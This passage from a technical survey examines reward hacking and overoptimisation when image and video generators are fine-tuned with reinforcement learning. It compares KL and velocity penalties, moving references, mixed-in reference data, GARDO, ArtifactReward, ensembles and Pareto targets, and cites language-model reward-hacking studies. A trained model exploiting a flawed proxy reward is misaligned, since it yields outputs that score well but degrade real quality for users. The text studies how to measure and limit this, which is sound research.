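Flow-GRPO's penalty differs from the one in ORW-CFM-W2 only in the factor in front, which sets how much each time in the generation process counts. ORW-CFM-W2 weights all times equally, while Flow-GRPO's penalty is heaviest near the end of generation, so it protects fine detail much more than layout.

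The penalty's strength also depends on the sampler's noise level $a$. At $a = 0.1$, a given $\beta$ penalises the same change about 32 times as heavily as at $a = 0.7$, so a $\beta$ tuned for one sampler may be wrong for another.

Flow-GRPO's penalty, summed over the steps, is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the finished images of the original and trained models, as long as both use the random sampler. This bound has no exponential factor, so it gives a stronger guarantee than Theorem 3.

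The velocity penalty and the exact KL penalty have the same optimum in one simple case, where the images are again normally distributed and the flow-matching loss is weighted by the advantage instead of an exponential. With a velocity penalty of weight $\alpha$, training converges to a mean of $1/\alpha$, and the best trade-off between reward and an exact KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has a mean of $1/\beta$. For other distributions the match is only approximate, because the covariance changes during training.

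*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that exact Wasserstein and KL penalties would behave quite differently. A Wasserstein penalty grows with the distance each image moves, so it discourages turning pencil sketches into oil paintings and roughly preserves the share of each kind. But it may lead to unrealistic images. With a reward for brightness, for example, the way to brighten a handwritten digit with the lowest penalty is to turn its black background grey. A KL penalty discourages such images because the original model almost never makes them, but it doesn't depend on the distance between images, so probability can move freely between very different kinds. The squared velocity difference bounds both distances, so we can't tell from the "W2" in the method's name which behaviour to expect.

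### Results on Stable Diffusion 3 and small images

Fan and colleagues repeated their Stable Diffusion 3 experiment on "a cat in the sky" with the penalty and added it to RAFT and ReFT. The original model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity score of 4.78.

| Method | CLIP, no penalty | CLIP, penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
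| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty recovered a little over half of the diversity that ORW-CFM had lost and about a quarter of what RAFT and ReFT had lost.

The penalty also raised the CLIP score in every case, which a simple trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model does not predict. If both runs had reached their optimum, the penalised model could not have had a higher average reward, so the unpenalised runs probably stopped short of theirs. One possible reason is that a model trained only on its own images accumulates errors. The penalty may reduce this because the original network's output $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a stable target at every point, while the targets $u$ vary from sample to sample.

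These scores are averages over only 64 images for one prompt, and they don't measure variation between training runs. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. Fan and colleagues also used this penalty in AC-Flow, which had a lower CLIP score and less diversity without it in the results given earlier. When Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2-klein on several rewards at once, a mild KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) reduced early exploitation of secondary rewards such as PickScore. It also raised the final score on GenEval2, a test of prompt accuracy, compared with no penalty.

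On small images, the results look more like an ordinary trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model. Fan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to make images that compress well, with $\tau = 1$ and values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ rose, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to the original. They estimated the distance from the original with the bound from Theorem 3, which is the penalty itself up to a constant, so we would expect a larger $\alpha$ to reduce it. The fall in reward is more informative, because it shows that keeping the model closer to the original meant accepting a lower reward.

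In the even-digit task at $\tau = 10$, the model collapsed without a penalty, while increasing $\alpha$ to 0.8 preserved variety with little loss of reward. This is hard to reconcile with the exact minimiser. A digit with the top reward of 1 has a weight of about 22,000, so the original velocity's share of the minimiser would be only 0.004%. A pull that weak could matter only if the even digits' rewards were almost equal.

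### Flow-GRPO with and without KL

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. They set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. The quality scores below come from DrawBench, a separate set of prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
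|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the penalty prevented almost all of the damage that DeQA detects and lowered the task score by at most one percentage point. ImageReward rose above its original level, but the aesthetic score still fell slightly. DeQA detects fine-grained damage, which is the kind of change that Flow-GRPO's penalty weights most heavily.

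With PickScore, quality scores barely differed between the two runs, but the penalty prevented the diversity collapse described earlier. Liu and colleagues show the preserved variety with example images but do not measure it.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) found a similar benefit in discrete flow models, which generate an image as a set of tokens. With GenEval as the reward, a KL penalty of weight 0.01 reduced reward hacking and improved most of the other scores on DrawBench. *DanceGRPO* is the exception, as it found little difference without the penalty.

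### How much variety survives?

Passaro and colleagues measured how much variety a model loses under different penalties. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a 2026 method that weights the flow-matching loss by advantages and adds a squared velocity penalty. They ran each setting with three random seeds and evaluated the first saved model to reach a target score.

They generated 64 images for each prompt. They measured diversity with DreamSim, an image distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. They measured drift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of image features with those of the original model's images.

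| Task and target score | Penalty weight | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 95% | 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| GenEval, 95% | 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| GenEval, 95% | 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| Text rendering, 96% | 2 | 219 | 0.128 |
| Text rendering, 96% | 4 | 138 | 0.185 |
| Text rendering, 96% | 5 | 137 | 0.192 |

The original model's diversity was 0.302 on the GenEval prompts and 0.258 on the text prompts. Stronger penalties preserved more diversity, especially on text, but even the best settings left it 39% below the original on GenEval and 26% below on text. With a penalty weight of 4 on GenEval or 6 on text, the model failed to reach the target with every seed.

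Some of this loss of diversity is desirable. The original model often puts the zebra on the wrong side of the fire hydrant, and those mistakes add to its diversity score. But the same models were also less varied on DrawBench, whose prompts they had not been trained on. The original model scored 0.274 there, and the GenEval-trained model with a weight of 3 scored 0.214.

Passaro and colleagues could retain more variety by acting on the finished images as well. They kept the velocity penalty at a weight of 2 and added a second reward:

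$$r_{\text{extra}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\rho(x,x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is a power of the distance between two images' compressed codes. An image scores well if it is unlike the model's other images for the same prompt but close to the original model's images. At a GenEval score of 95%, this scoring gave a diversity of 0.200, against 0.184 for the best penalty alone, but training took about 7% longer. *iADD* (2026) also reports that its method without KL balances reward and diversity better than a KL penalty like the one in DPOK. It compares diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity.

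### Is the penalty just a way of stopping early?

In the ideal version of reward weighting, penalising distance from the original model is equivalent to stopping training early, as the derivation for repeated rounds showed. Gao and colleagues found the same for the gold reward in language models.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Flow-GRPO. With the penalty, the reward rose more slowly at first but eventually matched the unpenalised run's, while image quality stayed high. Their final scores alone don't prove that the penalty preserved quality, because the unpenalised model might have reached 95% on GenEval earlier, before its quality fell so far.

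Passaro and colleagues stopped every run soon after it reached the target score, so their comparison addresses the objection that the penalty is only a substitute for stopping early. At a score of 96% on text rendering, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 5 increased diversity by half and reduced drift by more than a third. If the objection were right, models with equal scores should have been about equally diverse.

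The difference probably arises because real training doesn't follow the ideal path. Many different models can draw the right number of giraffes and earn the same reward. Training on noisy batches can change colour or texture without affecting the count, and the unpenalised loss does not reverse those changes. A penalty favours the models closest to the original among those with the same score.

A stronger penalty can make training take longer. On text rendering, the run with a weight of 5 took about twice as long as the one with a weight of 2. The pattern was less regular on GenEval, where a weight of 2 was slightly faster than a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues warn that a heavy KL penalty can slow improvement in true quality as well as in the proxy reward, and that early stopping may end training while the model could still improve.

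The penalty and a held-out metric work well together. The penalty keeps the model closer to the original for a given reward, and the metric can still show when to stop training.

### Hacking that remains

Even with the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. This happens because the ideal penalised distribution is proportional to $q(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, so an image that the reward model overrates by 0.5 still gains a factor of $\exp(0.5/\beta)$ over an equally good image with an accurate score.

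In the earlier lighthouse example, a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives the same distribution as $1/\beta$ rounds of training. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model makes few garish images but also far fewer good oil paintings than it could. At $\beta = 0.1$, most images are garish. The proxy reward is no guide to the best setting, because it keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Nahim and colleagues describe a similar dilemma with ORW-CFM-W2's single fixed weight, where a strong penalty slows the gain in reward and a weak one risks collapse.

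The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the original, whether or not the images have improved. A model has to move some distance to learn to place objects correctly, and any penalty that allows this also allows harmful changes of the same size.

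## Can a model move far from its starting point without exploiting the reward?

Because a fixed penalty treats improvements like any other departure from the original model, it can hold back real progress. If two images earn the same reward but the original model makes one of them a thousand times less often, the ideal penalised model does too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, object to fixed reference models on these grounds. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven, and measured how often the count was right:

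| Training (2,000 steps) | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The stronger penalty held back a skill the model could learn. Longer training might have closed the gap, as it did in Liu and colleagues' penalised runs.

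### How GARDO works

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) makes four changes to the usual penalised training.

1. **Estimate uncertainty.** Two auxiliary scorers, an aesthetic model and ImageReward, also judge each image. Write $\mathrm{win}(x)$ for the fraction of other images in the batch that $x$ beats. The uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \mathrm{win}_{\text{training reward}}(x) - \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{win}_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + \mathrm{win}_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

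2. **Penalise selectively.** The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$, at first the top 10%.
3. **Replace the reference.** The current model becomes the new reference whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps at the latest.
4. **Favour unusual good images.** An image's positive advantage is multiplied by its distance from the most similar image in its group. Negative advantages stay the same.

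Suppose a picture of a sign beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty $U$ is $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$, so the penalty probably applies. A picture that ranks high only on the auxiliary scores has a negative $U$ and is not penalised.

GARDO also adjusts the 10% share, raising it by a tenth when the batch's average $U$ exceeds every value in a recent window and lowering it by a tenth when the average falls below them all. As defined, however, this average can't measure disagreement, because any score without ties has an average win rate of one half. The average of $U$ is therefore zero unless the training reward has ties. As more images earn perfect scores, ties become more common and the average falls, which would shrink the share, but in practice it stayed at around 10%.

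The distance in the fourth step comes from DINOv3, a network that turns images into feature vectors. The original model's images for one prompt were about 0.22 apart on average, and the nearest image is closer than that. As written, the formula therefore shrinks most positive advantages to less than a quarter of their size, but shrinks those of unusual images less. Because it multiplies the advantage and leaves negative ones unchanged, a bad image gets no benefit from being unusual.

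### What GARDO preserves

He and colleagues first tried the method on a small diffusion model that produced points from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Several clusters had high rewards, including a central one with a tenth of the others' density under the original model. Ordinary training barely raised the reward when the KL weight was large, and the model collapsed to a few clusters when it was small. The diversity step alone recovered several clusters, including the central one, while full GARDO found all the high-reward clusters and reached the maximum reward. The experiment tested variety, since the aim was only to cover those clusters.

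The image experiments did involve flawed rewards. Training lasted 2,000 steps for GenEval and 600 for text rendering, and the quality and diversity scores come from DrawBench:

| Training reward and method | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, fixed penalty | 81% | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
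| GenEval, GARDO without step 4 | 95% | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 95% | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, fixed penalty | 86% | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 92% | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO learned about as fast as unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage, although its HPSv3 score on GenEval still ended below the original model's. He and colleagues also list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but both helped to choose which images to penalise. The diversity score isn't fully independent either, because it uses the same DINOv3 features as the fourth step. None of these runs tests the selective penalty and the moving reference separately, so we can't tell which helped more.

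The fixed penalty gave better quality scores but a lower task score, so it is unclear how it would compare at equal reward. An experiment with DiffusionNFT provides better evidence. With a fixed penalty, the model reached 90% on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. With GARDO, it reached 95% after 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. But diversity fell to about 14 in both runs, so GARDO's diversity step did not prevent a large loss in this experiment.

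Passaro and colleagues add their diversity bonus to the advantage instead of multiplying the two. In one version, an image gets a smaller bonus when its features resemble the average of the model's other images for that prompt. Unlike an ordinary reward, this bonus shrinks as a kind of image becomes common. On text rendering, this version reached 96% with 17% more diversity than their strongest successful velocity penalty, and took 1% longer to train. An added bonus can raise the advantage of a poor but unusual image, so its weight has to be chosen carefully.

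### When every scorer has the same blind spot

GARDO detects an overrated image only if the auxiliary scorers rate it lower than the training reward does. Suppose the training reward and both auxiliary scorers rank garish lighthouses above all other images. The three win rates are then nearly equal, $U$ is close to zero, and GARDO does not penalise the garish images. It penalises other images instead, because it always selects a fixed share of the batch.

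The training reward and the other automatic scores are more likely to miss the same flaws when the training reward is itself a preference model than when it is a narrow rule. Text-recognition software, for example, ignores blurry backgrounds, which ImageReward and the aesthetic score may penalise. He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2, a preference model, and GARDO did better than Flow-GRPO on other automatic scores. But those scores may share some of HPS's errors, as the aesthetic score seemed to in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

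### Does a moving reference let drift accumulate?

In theory, the model's movement accumulates each time the reference is replaced, just as it does over repeated rounds of reward weighting. If each stretch of training between replacements reaches its penalised optimum, $k$ stretches with weight $\beta$ are equivalent to one with weight $\beta/k$. GARDO replaces its reference at least every 100 steps, so a run of 2,000 steps has about 20 stretches or more. With $\beta = 0.04$, that would correspond to a fixed penalty weight of 0.002 or less. Stretches of 100 steps probably stop short of their optimum, which makes the total movement smaller.

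The KL loss measures only the distance from the latest reference, so it can't show this drift. To measure it, a developer would need to compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. In GARDO's text-rendering run, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 92% to 96%, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0. These declines are small, but they are in the direction we would expect from accumulated drift.

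Another argument for moving the reference is that it can make learning easier. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Policy-gradient training raises the average reward but makes the best answer extremely rare, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final model pulls the model back only once the best answer has almost disappeared. Replacing the reference regularly allows a stronger penalty, which makes each stage of training easier, and successive stages can still reach the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of language models. The optimum is defined by the reward used in training, so if that reward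 is a flawed proxy, success would mean reaching the images it scores highest.

Language-model experiments suggest that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged them with a separate gold reward model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, repeatedly replacing the reference model raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched the resulting gold score. Before each replacement, they kept training after the reward had levelled off. During that time, the reward became less sensitive to small changes in the model's weights, and the proxy's errors on the model's answers became smaller.

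GARDO may replace its reference too soon to get this benefit. The results vary even for language models. On a broader set of instructions, moving references did slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest model Ackermann and colleagues tested (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against replacing the reference model every 100 steps or so unless the algorithm is designed for it. If the reference is meant to protect the original model's abilities, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier. Zhu and colleagues' method always keeps the original guided model as the reference, but varies the strength of the penalty with each image's reward.

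### Mixing reference data into every round

Another way to limit drift is to include images from the original model, or real photographs, in each round's training data. Ferbach and colleagues analyse this for their loop of users picking favourites. For every reference image, the next model trains on $\lambda$ picked images:

$$p_{N+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,q(x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_N(x)\,H_N(x)$$

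Here $q$ is the reference distribution, which is also the loop's starting point, and $H_N(x)$ is again $K$ times the probability that $x$ wins against $K-1$ rivals. Each kind of image keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its original share, so none can disappear.

With unlimited candidates, the lighthouse model eventually produces only oil paintings if it is trained on picked images alone. If the training data instead contains equal numbers of reference and picked images ($\lambda = 1$), the shares settle at 43% sketches, 30% watercolours and 27% oil paintings, and the average reward rises from 0.25 to only 0.42.

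Theorem 2.3 guarantees a minimum improvement after any number of rounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[e^r] + \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The guaranteed gain is small. With four candidates and $\lambda = 0.25$, it raises the lighthouse model's average of $e^r$ from 1.366 to 1.377. The guarantee applies to the reward used to make the picks, so it ensures better images only if that reward is accurate.

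Theorem 2.4 limits the drift. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N\,\|\,q) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that $H_N(x)$ is at most $K$. If an image's probability is at most $m$ times its original value, then after the next round it is at most $(1+\lambda K m)/(1+\lambda)$ times its original value. Over repeated rounds, this bound converges to $m = 1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$, so the KL divergence is at most $\log m$.

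With $K = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, no image can ever become more than four times as probable as it was at the start. Garish lighthouses that start at 0.1% can't exceed 0.4%, however much the reward model overrates them. But the cap prevents exploitation by keeping the model close to its starting point, so it limits good images too. A model that draws ten objects correctly 1% of the time could never get beyond 4%.

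The condition on $\lambda$ is also strict. With four candidates, picked images must make up less than a quarter of the training images. The CIFAR-10 experiment where real photographs kept the classes balanced used two photographs for every picked image, so the theorem applies to it only if users choose between two candidates. The average reward in that experiment rose before levelling off.

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses reference data without such a cap. Its method, DDRL, adds the ordinary diffusion loss on these data to a reward-maximising update. The data can be real or generated by the original model before training starts.

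They argue that the usual KL penalty fails because it compares the two models on the trained model's own half-finished images. As these images become less like the reference model's training data, its predictions become less reliable. In one run with a strong penalty, the measured KL divergence stayed stable while noise textures appeared in the videos. Using reference data instead keeps the comparison on images for which the reference model predicts well.

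DDRL's ideal target is still the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, so an overrated image gains as much as it would under an exact KL penalty. The practical algorithm also omits a transformation of the reward that the proof requires, so the evidence for DDRL is mainly experimental. Ye and colleagues used it to train the video generator Cosmos2.5. In blind comparisons with the original model, people preferred DDRL's videos 32% of the time and the original's 16%, and the rest were ties. Videos from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO won at most 8% of their comparisons with the original and lost at least 32%.

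In a separate text-to-video test, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL (0.715 against 0.604), but human voters preferred DDRL by 10.5 percentage points. Across eight settings, DDRL beat the original model by 4 to 23 points. Ye and colleagues thus improved the videos with a smaller rise in the reward.

### Alternating between conflicting rewards

A loop can also keep several kinds of image without any reference data, if different picks follow different rewards. In the version that Falahati and colleagues study, reward $r_1$ governs each pick with probability $\omega$ and reward $r_2$ governs it otherwise. With unlimited candidates, one round gives

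$$p_{N+1}(x) = p_N(x)\left(\omega\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-\omega)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_N}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

Suppose 60% of picks come from people who choose only watercolours and 40% from people who choose only oil paintings. The next model's training set then has those proportions, however common each style was before. As watercolours become more common, the average $\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]$ rises, so each watercolour gains less weight. This 60/40 split also maximises the product of the two groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share of the picks. Economists call this a weighted Nash bargaining solution.

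Real preferences overlap, so each group sometimes picks the other's favourites. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a group's score for its own favourites and its score for the other group's. If the gap is the same for both groups and each group's favourites score almost equally, the long-run share of the first group's favourites lies between

$$\frac{\omega-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\omega}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta}$$

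With $\omega = 0.5$ and a gap of 3, the share stays between 47% and 53%. With a gap below 0.69, the bounds no longer rule out collapse.

The result also requires that no compromise image scores well under both rewards. With equal groups and a gap of 3, as long as the two favourites are equally common, an image that both groups score less than 0.64 below their favourites would gain share in every round. Falahati and colleagues saw the effect of such compromises in a model of two Gaussian clusters, where the output merged into a region between the preferred points when they were less than about 2 units apart.

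In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a flow-matching model was trained with rewards for different classes. Variety was measured by the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 when all samples belong to one class and 2.30 when they are split equally among ten. A single reward gave 0.03, two balanced rewards gave 1.10 and five gave 1.69. But with a 30–70 split between two rewards, the entropy was only 0.04. It would have been at least 0.61 if the classes had kept those shares, so the less common preference had almost vanished. The separation that protects the less common preference in the theory evidently did not hold in this experiment.

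Conflicting rewards don't protect against an error they share. If watercolour lovers and oil-painting lovers both overrate garish colours, a garish image can score above average under both rewards. Both terms in the update then raise its probability, and garish images become more common, as they would under a single reward.

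## Can better rewards prevent overoptimisation?

Penalties, moving references and mixed-in reference data limit how far a model moves, but the reward still overrates the same images. Correcting the reward is a more direct remedy. Hong and colleagues began by testing whether existing rewards detect defects like the malformed rackets and duplicated limbs that appeared in all their training runs.

### Do reward models notice defects?

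The test used 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. Human annotators had judged one image in each pair free of visible defects and the other defective. A reward model earned one point for scoring the defect-free image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
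| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance. Several studies use DeQA to check whether training has damaged a model's images, but a model could keep a good DeQA score while drawing more malformed hands.

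The object detector failed differently, giving both images the same score in 71% of pairs. When the scores differed, it was usually right. In Flow-GRPO, images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so this detector would neither encourage nor discourage most defects. HPS never gave both images the same score, so it would favour the defective image in nearly half of the pairs.

### Adding a reward for sound images

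Hong and colleagues' own reward, ArtifactReward, comes from asking an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They started with a short version of the question. An automatic procedure then tried it on about 200 labelled images, analysed a sample of the mistakes, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. The final version includes instructions to look for faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is $p_{\text{no}}/(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}})$, where $p_{\text{no}}$ and $p_{\text{yes}}$ are the model's probabilities of answering "no" and "yes". The model's weights never change, so a developer could rebuild the reward with little computation when new kinds of defect appear.

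Hong and colleagues then repeated their Janus-Pro training runs with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o judged the images on the WISE benchmark. Each cell shows the score without and with ArtifactReward:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
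| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

The 7B model gives the clearest evidence. Training with HPS alone made its images less realistic than the original model's, but adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the original's. Their match to the prompt barely recovered, though, and stayed slightly below the original model's. Aesthetic scores fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues regard as an expected side effect of less exaggerated colour.

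The main doubt is about the judge, because GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models and may miss the same faults. ArtifactReward was also wrong on about a fifth of the test pairs, and long training could increase the defects it misses.

### Larger reward models

In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reward-model size on image and video generators. Its reward model is given a new image and a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes", meaning that the new image is better. Each reference is the best of several images the generator produced before reinforcement learning.

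They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to fine-tune two image generators with ReFL. People then scored the images out of 100 on whether they showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The accuracy column shows how often each reward model correctly predicted human choices in datasets it wasn't trained on.

| Reward model | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
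| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 70% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 72% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 72% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 81% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This evidence is stronger than most because it relies on human judgement. Seedream improved with every increase in the reward model's size, while FLUX.1-dev got most of its gain from the 2-billion-parameter model. Size also mattered more than the format of the reward. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing an ordinary score with the comparison raised Seedream's result only from 80.7 to 81.6.

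The claim that large reward models resist hacking has weaker support. Wu and colleagues base it on the variance of the reward, which stayed high late in training with the 26-billion-parameter model and nearly vanished with the small ones. Low variance can mean that the images have become uniform, but Ferbach and colleagues' analysis shows that variance also shrinks when a loop succeeds with an accurate reward. A model can also exploit a flaw while its scores still vary. The human scores cover only the match to the prompt, so they can't reveal over-saturated colours or malformed limbs.

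### Averaging several judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose judge $k$ gives the score

$$r_k(x) = g(x) + e_{\text{shared}}(x) + e_k(x)$$

where $g$ is the gold reward, all judges make the shared error, and $e_k$ is the judge's own error. Averaging $K$ judges divides the variance of the individual errors by $K$ but leaves the shared error untouched. If all the terms are independent and normally distributed, the part of each extra point of average score that reflects real quality is

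$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(e_{\text{shared}}) + \mathrm{Var}(e_k)/K}$$

With variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.75, this is 50% for one judge and 71% for five, and it can never exceed 80%.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the error they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that subtracting the judges' average score from each judge's score $r_k$ cancels this error, so the judges can agree perfectly on an overrated image. The paper also distinguishes errors that depend only on the prompt, which are harmless because they shift the scores of all images for that prompt equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

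In experiments on language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models. Ensembles worked best when their members came from separate pre-training runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs, presumably because such members share fewer errors. Some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged answers to school mathematics problems. The combined reward rose more smoothly than a single judge's, but with long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

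For images, Hong and colleagues' combination of HPS and an object detector helped only partly. Results on the defect pairs suggest why. HPS's accuracy was close to chance and the detector usually gave both images the same score, so averaging the two could not reliably identify the image with the defect. ArtifactReward helped because it measures something neither of them does.

### Setting a limit for each prompt

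A weighted sum lets a large gain on one reward hide a loss on another. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, add that the highest achievable score differs between prompts, so using one target for all prompts encourages the model to exploit the rewards. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the summed rewards. The constant has no effect on the gradient, but the loss still pushes every score up, even for prompts where good images can't score any higher.

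Their method instead takes its targets from images the generator can already make:

1. **Find the targets.** The original model makes 50 images per prompt. The program keeps the Pareto frontier, meaning the images that no other image beats on one reward while at least equalling them on the rest. With scores of (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3) on two rewards, only the image at (0.5, 0.3) drops out.
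2. **Train towards them.** Optimal transport matches the scores of new, inferior images to the frontier at the smallest total squared distance. Training moves the scores along these matches by differentiating through the rewards.
3. **Remove failing rewards.** GPT-4o inspects images at intervals. If it sees early signs of collapse, it drops the responsible reward and training resumes from an earlier saved model.
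4. **Raise the targets.** With the remaining rewards, each image's targets are the better images in the current batch.

Ba and colleagues used four rewards. In their tests, CLIP predicted 60% of human choices, HPS 73%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88% each. ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by the same group. GPT-4o removed CLIP and HPS from the set. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo this way raised both the ICT and HP scores of 48% of images. The figure was 36% for training on HP alone and 26% to 30% for training on weighted sums of all four rewards. Only 17% of images improved on all four rewards, although that was still the best result.

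Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the method's images to the original model's 76% of the time and to a weighted sum's 80% of the time, but to those from HP alone only 61% of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using an accurate reward. Adding the GPT-4o check to the fixed targets also helped, reducing the share of images that got worse on every reward from 7.2% to 4.3%.

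### Scoring the compressed code

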